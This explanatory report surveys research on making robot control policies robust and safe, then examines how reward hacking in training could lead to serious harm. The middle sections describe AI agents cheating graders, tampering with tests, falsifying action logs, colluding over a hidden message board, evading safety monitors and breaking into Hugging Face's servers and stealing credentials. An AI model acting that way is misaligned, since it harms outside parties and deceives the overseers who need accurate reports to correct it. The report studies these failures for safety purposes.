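A transfer experiment supports the claim better. The researchers moved trained policies to tasks with rotated images and motor noise, then continued training them there. RIPT-VLA's success rate fell with further training, while RobustVLA's rose by 8 points on opening a drawer and 16 on placing a bowl.

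The penalties themselves helped only modestly. RobustVLA beat RIPT-VLA by 1.7 points with disturbed images and 4.3 points with motor noise. At the strongest motor noise, it still succeeded only 22.7% of the time. These tests also did not include moved objects or changed starting poses, which had caused some of the largest losses in the earlier robot tests.

### Safety as a limit on expected cost

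A robot can complete its task reliably and still break things along the way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, measured this with simulated household robots. SPOC, a model trained by imitation, found and fetched an object in 14% of episodes, with an average safety cost (roughly a count of unsafe events) of 14 per episode. FLaRe, which adds reinforcement learning that rewards only task success, raised the success rate to 60.5% and the safety cost to 43.4.

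The obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. But the designer then has to guess the right size for the penalty. If it is too small, the robot accepts collisions to finish more tasks, and if it is too large, the robot may hardly move. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer set a limit on harm instead:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

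J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and b is the limit. If there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and limit.

A standard way to solve this problem is to combine the reward and the cost in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

The *multiplier* λ acts as a price for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

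new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − b))

λ rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. Suppose a shortcut earns the robot 0.5 extra points of reward and causes three extra collisions. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for the collisions is 0.3, so the shortcut is worth taking. If the robot exceeds its limit and λ rises to 0.2, the penalty becomes 0.6 and the shortcut is no longer worth taking.

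Zhang and colleagues applied this method to SPOC in a set of 150,000 simulated indoor scenes. They looked for five kinds of unsafe behaviour:

- The robot gets stuck in a narrow corner or keeps colliding there.
- It hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- It damages fragile objects near the one it is handling.
- It makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
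- It touches dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove or exposed wiring.

Each unsafe event adds 1 to the cost. The table gives the success rate and then the average cost per episode.

| Model | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe, rewarded for success | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
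| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA had the lowest cost on all three tasks and a slightly higher success rate than FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues report an overall cost reduction of 83.58%, which pools the three tasks. The reductions on the separate tasks were 85%, 95% and 81%. (The paper gives the cost of fetching as 8.98 in a second table, which would make the last reduction 79%.)

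The adjustable penalty seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0.01 to 10, none that kept the cost within the limit matched SafeVLA's success rate. The training scenes mattered too. In one-room scenes without the planted hazards, where the robot had little chance to learn to avoid them, the same algorithm produced a policy with a cost of 5.0 and a success rate of 64.5% on finding objects.

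SafeVLA also behaved more safely than FLaRe and SPOC in tests where new goals and unfamiliar instructions made almost every attempt fail. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7, apparently because it kept colliding with things as it tried to finish. SPOC's was 14.6 and SafeVLA's was 2.2.

### What an average limit allows

A limit on expected cost controls the average across episodes, so individual episodes can still be unsafe. If the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per episode, a robot can meet it with one collision in every tenth episode, or with ten collisions in every hundredth episode and none in the others. Ten collisions in one episode could mean that the robot keeps striking someone who has fallen. A robot that performs 20 tasks a day could have about 730 collisions a year and still meet the limit.

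In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, no SafeVLA episode had a total cost above 10, while FLaRe's worst episode reached 358. This is a large improvement, but the constraint itself does not guarantee it.

The choice of limit also matters. For finding objects, the researchers set it at 2.32, which was 20% of FLaRe's cost after training. This is a big improvement on FLaRe, but few people would want a household robot that does two unsafe things every time it looks for an object. They also tried a stricter and a looser limit:

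| Limit per episode | Measured cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 1.16 | 82% |
| 2.32 | 1.85 | 86.5% |
| 5.80 | 5.91 | 87% |

Halving the limit from 2.32 lowered success by only about 4 points. The experiment doesn't show how much success would remain at a limit close to zero.

The policy also satisfies the limit only under conditions like those in training. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the simulated homes, SafeVLA's average cost for finding objects rose to 3.1, 2.5 and 3.0, respectively. With all three changes together, it was 3.2. All four averages exceed the limit of 2.32. For fetching objects, changed colours raised the average cost to 15.3, so some episodes must have gone over 10, the highest total in the main tests. SafeVLA was still much safer than FLaRe had been under normal conditions.

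The cost also depends on which unsafe behaviours are listed and how they are weighted. Touching a lit stove and bumping into a corner each add 1, although touching the stove could start a fire. Separate limits or higher costs for severe harms could fix this. A hazard that nobody listed would still add nothing to the cost, as with any other misspecified reward.

### Practising in an imagined world

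SafeVLA learned by causing thousands of accidents in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves policy training into a video world model, so that the policy can try dangerous movements without a physical robot performing them. The starting policy is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that was trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. The policy proposes 16 different attempts from one camera image and instruction, and the world model generates video of what each attempt would lead to, eight steps at a time.

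Two smaller networks then judge each attempt. One scores the generated frames for task success. The other takes the world model's internal representation of the scene and the proposed movements, and predicts the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle at each step. GRPO normalises the task scores and the safety costs separately, then combines them:

advantage = task advantage − η × cost advantage

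The multiplier η works the same way as λ. With a safety limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, an average cost of 0.5 raises η by 0.015, and an average cost of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005.

An attempt's cost is the average predicted contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps. This keeps many safe steps from masking a few dangerous ones in the average, but it does not rule out a short collision. If the network predicts a contact probability of 1 in three steps and 0 in the others, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. If all 16 attempts have the same predicted cost, their cost advantages are all zero, so that update favours the attempts that did the task best, however high η is.

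The main test was SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles. An attempt is a safe success only if the robot completes the task without a collision. When the obstacles were near the target object, as in training, *SafeDojo* had a safe-success rate 8.25 points above the best competing method's. When they were farther away, along the robot's path, it was only competitive with the strongest method that used no world model. On five tasks with a real robot arm, it had the highest average safe-success rate.

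The method still needs some dangerous trials, because the networks first have to learn what a collision looks like. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which contained collisions. They then adapted the system to the real robot using only collision-free demonstrations, 50 per task. This protected the robot, but it meant the contact predictor never learned from a real collision.

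A learned world also introduces its own errors. The video model generates each new set of frames from its earlier output, so a small mistake can grow as the attempt continues. The researchers sometimes froze the model's input frames during training to make it more tolerant of bad input, which may slow the growth of errors but cannot eliminate them.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation makes such errors more dangerous because it can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a mug disappears behind a box and the world model loses track of it. A path through the mug's position then looks short and safe. Training makes the robot more likely to take that path, and the real robot hits the mug. A higher η would not help, since the predicted cost of the collision is zero.

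### Safety inside or outside the policy

All of these methods leave the final decision to the policy. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that robots also need separate components that can stop an unsafe action. Without them, even a well-trained policy may meet a hazard it has never seen and make a mistake that nothing prevents the robot from carrying out. Training data also rarely contain catastrophic failures, so the policy has little chance to learn about them.

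Kim and colleagues propose a design with two gates. A *decision gate* checks the plan before the robot starts, and can reject it or ask the user a question. An *action gate* checks each motor command and can change or block it. They want both because the gates catch different mistakes. A collision filter doesn't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, while a language model that does detect this is too slow to prevent a sudden collision.

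Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, tested a filter of this general kind in simulated homes. The designer writes a rule with time limits, such as "visit these three areas within 180 steps and never enter those two". Before each step, the filter simulates what would happen if the robot took each possible action and a backup policy, trained only to satisfy the rule, then took over. It removes every action after which the backup policy could no longer satisfy the rule, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the robot's policy gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the filter removes the first, the other two become 75% and 25%.

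The robots satisfied the rule in all 200 runs with each of six combinations of policy and backup. Without the filter they never did, which is unsurprising because nobody had told them about the rule. The filter did reduce success at the main task, finding a laptop:

| Policy | How it learned | No filter | With the filter, two backup policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | Imitation | 81.5% | 71.5% and 59.0% |
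| PoliFormer | Reinforcement learning from scratch | 100% | 97.5% and 85.0% |
| FLaRe | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 99.0% and 95.5% |

The filter pushes the robot into places it would not otherwise go, and the policies trained with reinforcement learning handled this much better than SPOC did. The comparison covers only three policies, so other differences between them could contribute to the gap, but the result fits the idea that practice teaches a policy to continue from unfamiliar situations.

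The perfect record depends on strong assumptions. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot will satisfy the rule if the filter predicts its movements exactly and the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the start. They also assume a static home with a known map. The proof no longer applies if a real robot's wheels slip or a child walks into the room.

People who train safety into the policy make a similar objection to filters in general. *SafeDojo* argues that control barrier functions, a common type of filter, need precise models of objects and careful camera calibration, which are impractical in an open-ended environment. A trained policy can learn to recognise obstacles from images and plan around them early, while a filter that steps in late may have no good option left. Kim and colleagues themselves give an example in which a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child enters its path,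 and a simple rule against hot objects near children makes it freeze with the pan in its hand. They propose having the gates work together, so that the robot slows down, keeps a metre away instead of the usual 30 centimetres, and puts the pan down farther from the child.

Safety training and filtering are compatible, and the evidence favours using both. SafeVLA's training greatly reduced unsafe behaviour, but changing colours was enough to make the trained policy exceed its safety limit. Yüksel and Aksaray's filter enforced its rule every time, but only for hazards that someone could mark on a map. A filter also has less to correct when the policy seldom proposes dangerous actions.

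A guardrail may need to be a foundation model itself to recognise less predictable hazards, which makes it harder to keep independent of the policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different developers often share training data and design choices, so they may fail in the same situations. For example, the guardrail adds no protection if neither it nor the policy can detect a clear glass on a glass table.

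## How could these failures lead to catastrophic harm?

A robot that spills a can, or a coding agent that fakes a test result, does limited damage. The worry is that the same kind of training could produce a system that does harm on a very large scale, for example by attacking the computers that run hospitals or power grids. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards the model for cheating.
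2. The model learns to pursue the score itself, and not just to repeat a few tricks.
3. It carries this habit into new tasks, including some outside training.
4. It has enough skill and access to do serious damage.

No step requires the model to have harm as a goal. An example of the last step occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers while trying to pass a test. The evidence for the earlier steps is more mixed.

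### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Whether training makes cheating more frequent depends on how much reward honest attempts receive. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a broken task with no solution. Seven honest attempts fail, and one attempt passes by tampering with the test. GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest attempt about −0.4, so the update makes cheating more likely. If all eight attempts are honest, they all fail and the update changes nothing. A broken task can therefore teach a model only to cheat, unless the reward also gives credit for reporting the problem.

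OpenAI found impossible tasks in its own training. Its technical report on the July incident describes an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, which accidentally made the task impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and attempted, unsuccessfully, to break through to the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was given the task of recreating a piece of software. It exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original program into its answer and received a high reward. The agent had considered in its written reasoning whether this was allowed, then continued.

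OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. As the run went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI measured this itself, using monitors it had adjusted after the incident to catch such behaviour. But the claim that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat needs little proof, and Rogero calls it "almost tautologically true".

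### A trick or a goal?

A model that often cheats may have learned only a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model or test program in training, a scorer in an evaluation, or a monitor in everyday use.

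Training rarely exposes a reward-seeker, because it acts just like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards good work. Similarly, the CoinRun agents' behaviour in training didn't show which goal they had learned, and moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed this. Varying the tasks may not work for a reward-seeker, because a model that predicts the grader correctly still earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalise.

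Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour follows. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals from a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never describe how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The basic measure is:

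gap = R(grader prefers A, leadership prefers B) − R(grader prefers B, leadership prefers A)

R is the share of programs in style A. If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is +50 percentage points and the model follows the grader. A negative gap means it follows the leadership. For averages across many tasks, the researchers use the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

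Each part of this design deals with a problem. In early trials that changed only one party's preference, the models often assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. If the prompt simply states what the grader wants, a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code users would prefer.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The gaps mostly pointed to the party that version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers think this version had not learned its role well enough.

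They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other parties changed little. But the increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main evaluations.

A preference for one code style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

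| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty had come to depend on what it thought would score well. When it believed that the grader valued honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did (91% against 76%). The same pattern appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

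The exact rates need some care because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew its attention to honesty. These checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would get.

Training a model to reward hack can make it more reward-seeking in general. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's history of cheating how strongly it now pursues the score.

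### Does the habit carry over?

A model that learns to cheat for reward in coding exercises can also start to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and also began to consider harmful goals and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misaligned models. RLHF made it behave well in chat but not in programming.

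Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning harmful behaviour that appears as a side effect of training on something narrower. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights and training environments private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

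The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 invented documents. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

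When the loopholes were in the prompt, all four Olmo and GPT-OSS models learned to cheat in most settings. With documents alone, only the Olmo models did. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than cheating. The table shows the four document-trained runs that learned to cheat. Overall misalignment is an average over six tests, and the other columns show two of them.

| Run | Overall misalignment | "Frame Colleague" test | "Monitor Disruption" test |
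|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the worst run, the "Frame Colleague" test alone accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. The control for that run had also become slightly misaligned, which makes the difference between the two less clear. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, reading the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't be the only cause. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but became significantly less misaligned.

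In this experiment, models trained with a larger KL penalty were less misaligned, but they more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suspect that these models memorised the cheat rather than reasoning their way to it, which might explain why the cheating carries over less to other behaviour.

Anthropic's later experiment gives stronger evidence, though for a narrower kind of carry-over. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents it as early research into how misalignment arises. To study how reward hacking affects a model's behaviour, Anthropic took a model of the same class as Claude Opus and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 production environments that the researchers knew were open to reward hacking. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run whose developers made little effort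 to prevent hacking. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

In one simulated cyber test, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had real internet access and was not permitted to attack anything outside the test. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In a simulation modelled on the July incident, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials, searched for the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared real, then attacked it.

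The model also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. But it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation, research sabotage or interest in reward beyond the current episode.

The starting checkpoint, which had not yet trained in the 80 environments, never made an unauthorised attack. This control is useful but incomplete, because Hacker-Opus had not only learned to hack but also had much more reinforcement learning. Training a third model in the same environments with the exploits closed, as Golechha and colleagues did, would separate the effects of these two differences.

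The behavior that carried over from training also differed between the two Anthropic experiments. The 2025 model considered harmful goals and sabotaged safety research, while Hacker-Opus seems to have pursued only a high score. Together with the open-model results, these experiments suggest that cheating in training can lead to harm elsewhere, but that the form of harm varies with the model and the training method.

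### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, without the cyber safeguards in OpenAI's public products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

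The trouble began in training in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving notes for one another in an internal service for installing software. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. In late June, a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but they decided that the test could continue. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's report as an account of warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

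METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

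Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and traced the attack to its agents the next day. It says no OpenAI customer data was affected.

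The agents were apparently trying to fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read ExploitGym's published description and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found the flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive.

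OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. The agents acted on what they believed about the grader, even though they were wrong, which makes the incident a good example of reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents that drove the attack had also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

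Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but put its goal first. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part in it. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, which METR found in about 7% of the records it examined, mostly as small tests. In these cases, the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but a false record could mislead a person just as easily.

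Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits METR's findings, but it is not very reassuring, because the agents did serious damage without intending to.

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs and tightened its security. On 18 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had also paused some of its AI training for that long. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

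### Did rewarded cheating cause it?

OpenAI says only that the cheating it had reinforced in training "may have contributed" to the incident. The timing supports this, since the research model trained during the weeks when agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet. The Hacker-Opus results also support it. A model trained on hackable tasks did similar things in a simulation of the incident, while the checkpoint it was trained from did not.

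But Hacker-Opus is another company's model, and the real incident had several possible causes. OpenAI also lists persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a tendency for agents to adopt one another's goals. It thinks the communication began with training that taught agents to work in teams, which is a legitimate skill. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

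Models can also cause this kind of harm without seeking reward. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after a testing partner mistakenly connected the models to the internet. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), which covers the first three, says that Anthropic saw no sign of an attempt to cheat. Anthropic blames poor security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Removing every exploit from training might therefore leave some of the danger.

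### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The July attack was far from catastrophic and ended within three days, once Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. A larger disaster would need a more important target, more capable agents or slower detection. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held clues about the scorer. If a hospital's network had seemed to hold those clues, the agents could have attacked it for the same reason, though some might have refused.

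Harm could also come through a model's users. If a model gives dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, someone could get that advice by putting a made-up grader in a prompt, and the damage would depend on whether they could carry it out. Højmark and colleagues mention a third possibility, in which a reward-seeking model tries to seize control of the process that scores it. Anyone who tried to restore the correct score would then be an obstacle to the model. Hacker-Opus tried to take over a grader, but only in a simulation, and nothing suggests that it planned to keep control afterwards.

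One reason to doubt the argument is that the misbehaviour seems to need a grader. If Hacker-Opus is typical, a reward-seeking model will behave well in most conversations. However, many of the tasks given to agents include something that resembles a grader, such as unit tests or a monitoring program. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that agents in real coding sessions often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions involved flagrant or highly consequential cases. A model may also misbehave because it wrongly believes a grader is present.

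The lack of self-preservation is more reassuring. A model that optimizes only for its score in the current episode has no incentive to resist being replaced afterwards, or to behave well for months while waiting for a chance to act. Developers can interrupt it, retrain it and learn from its mistakes. Many of the worst scenarios require a model with longer-term aims, and experiments so far have not produced such a model by rewarding ordinary cheating at this scale.

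Some of the July agents' behavior looks less like the pursuit of a score within one episode. METR found that some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to produce information for the group. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the others. This does not prove that they had a long-term goal, though. Agents acting as recruiters looked for participants that were running out of time, and told one that it no longer had any score to lose.

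It is also hard to know how much weight to give the absence of worse behaviour. The researchers who trained Hacker-Opus say that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of a problem. Their search for self-preservation may have been more thorough, but it could have missed something for the same reason those tests did.

A reward-seeking model is easy to control through its rewards only if the grader is right and the model believes that it is being graded. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would score well. But reward models overrate flattery, vision-language models mark unfinished tasks as complete, and nobody grades most of what a deployed agent does.

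All of this evidence comes from language models. A robot model that barely uses its instructions is unlikely to have beliefs about a grader, so its reward hacks should stay closer to the habits it learned in training. That could change if developers use a reasoning language model to control the robot's movements.

### Closing the exploits

The most direct remedy is *environment hardening*, or removing exploits before training. Developers can hide tests, make files read-only, cut off network access and remove tasks that have no honest solution. If cheating never earns a reward, reinforcement learning can't strengthen it. Rogero reports broad agreement that hardening reduces reward hacking.

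It is difficult to block every exploit. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions that let agents find answers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the agents tried to get the same result with other commands. OpenAI removed credentials and blocked known weaknesses in its software service in early July, but the agents found new weaknesses within days. A more capable model can find exploits its developers don't know about.

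Partial hardening may also change which cheats a model learns. Rogero finds that models sometimes cheat more severely when easier cheats are blocked. If a task has no honest solution and the developer blocks the simple shortcut, only attempts that break something more serious still earn a reward. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, is therefore as important as closing exploits.

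Developers can also monitor training and penalise any cheating they catch. The Qwen team found that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Penalising a model for cheating that it describes in its written reasoning is risky, because the model can learn to cheat without writing about it.

### Permitting the exploits

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what the model learns from cheating that developers fail to prevent. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the reward is allowed.

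Suppose a model passes a coding task by rewriting the test. If the prompt told it to solve the problem honestly, the reward reinforces disobeying an instruction to score. If the prompt said that any way of passing was acceptable, the reward reinforces the same cheat, but not disobedience. The first model may learn to ignore rules that get in the way, while developers hope the second will learn only that cheating is fine when someone permits it. They then leave the permission out of the prompt when people use the model.

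The 2025 Anthropic experiment supported this idea. The Decoder reports that prompts encouraging hacking greatly reduced the model's wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it. Anthropic says it already uses the technique. The UK results are harder to reconcile with this idea. Golechha and colleagues also told their models not to use the loopholes. Most of the models cheated anyway, but this did not make them consistently misaligned.

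Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating, so a developer still gets a model that has practised exploiting its tests. Rogero writes that nobody understands very well why the method works, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations. Both cite a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. The model behaves well until something in the context triggers the old behaviour, so a developer whose tests lack that trigger would conclude the remedy had worked.

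## How are such systems tested, and what do the tests miss?

To find hidden failures before people rely on a system, testers deliberately change the conditions and check whether it fails. This works if they know which conditions matter and the system behaves in the test as it would in real use, but neither is safe to assume with a foundation model.

### The steps of a robustness test

A tester first states the conditions in which the system will be used. For a table-clearing robot, these might include the range of lighting, the kinds of dishes, the delay between the robot's computer and its motors, and whether children will be in the room. The tester then picks changes to those conditions, called *perturbations*, and sets the strength of each. Finally, the tester runs repeated trials with and without each perturbation and reports the results.

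*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared library of algorithms and tests. It specifies each perturbation by which part of the loop and which quantity change, how, by how much and when. In one perturbation, a simulated robot's motors weaken steadily to 80% of their strength over 1,000 steps. The specification also includes a random seed, so another laboratory can reproduce the random draws.

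Choosing how strong to make each disturbance is harder. Some of the library's tests make gravity 40% weaker or stronger than normal. No household robot will experience that, but the change can represent errors in how a simulator models weight. Measuring the real system first helps. For one robot task, the researchers marked how much of each disturbance occurs on the physical robot, so readers can see whether a failure falls within the normal range.

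Luck affects individual trials because starting scenes differ and many policies choose their actions partly at random. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen and colleagues matched every disturbed run to an undisturbed run with the same task and random seed, so an unusually easy starting scene helps both runs and doesn't distort the comparison.

The results should include an average and a worst case. For K conditions, these are:

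average = (1/K) · Σₖ J(π; Pₖ)

worst case = minₖ J(π; Pₖ)

J(π; Pₖ) is the expected return of policy π in condition k. This return can vary a lot between conditions. Chen, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the robot model π0.5 to put a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level tested, it kept 95% of its normal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the camera image was blurred. The average of the two, 64%, greatly overstates how well the robot performs with a blurred image.

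The report also needs a confidence interval, because a success rate from a few trials is imprecise. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval runs from about 85% to 94%.

### Robustness to one change need not carry over

Testing would take much less work if a policy that coped with one change could be trusted to cope with others. Chen, Hu and colleagues checked this with 17 algorithms designed for robustness or safety and 6 standard ones, under 273 perturbation settings. They trained each algorithm five times and ran each resulting policy for 20 episodes per condition. In the largest set of tests, the robust algorithms beat the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 points under the strongest. Both groups got worse as the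 changes grew.

No algorithm did best under every type of change. *Domain randomisation* varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training. Among algorithms that learned by interacting with a simulator, a version of it did best when the physics changed and when commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, which trains the policy against an adversary that corrupts its observations, did best when observations were disturbed and when actions were disturbed.

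Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's intended target does not fully predict its strengths. This seems right, but their comparison comes mostly from one simulated hopping robot, and they note that the ranking of algorithms depends on the task.

Two of the strongest algorithms were also tested under several changes at once. On the hopping robot, delaying commands by only 8 to 16 milliseconds was enough by itself to lower the score by about two-thirds. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter. With all the changes together, both algorithms fell below half of their normal score, which was worse than under any single change. A policy that passes separate tests for clutter and darkness may therefore fail in a room that is both cluttered and dark.

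Good performance did not guarantee safety. In a simulated drawer-opening task, two policies had the same 99.6% performance score under changed conditions. One stayed within its limit on strain to the arm's joints in 84% of episodes, while the other exceeded its limit in every episode.

### Conditions that nobody can list

All of these perturbations are simulator settings. A tester can vary them one by one for an agent that was trained from scratch and will only ever hop in that simulator.

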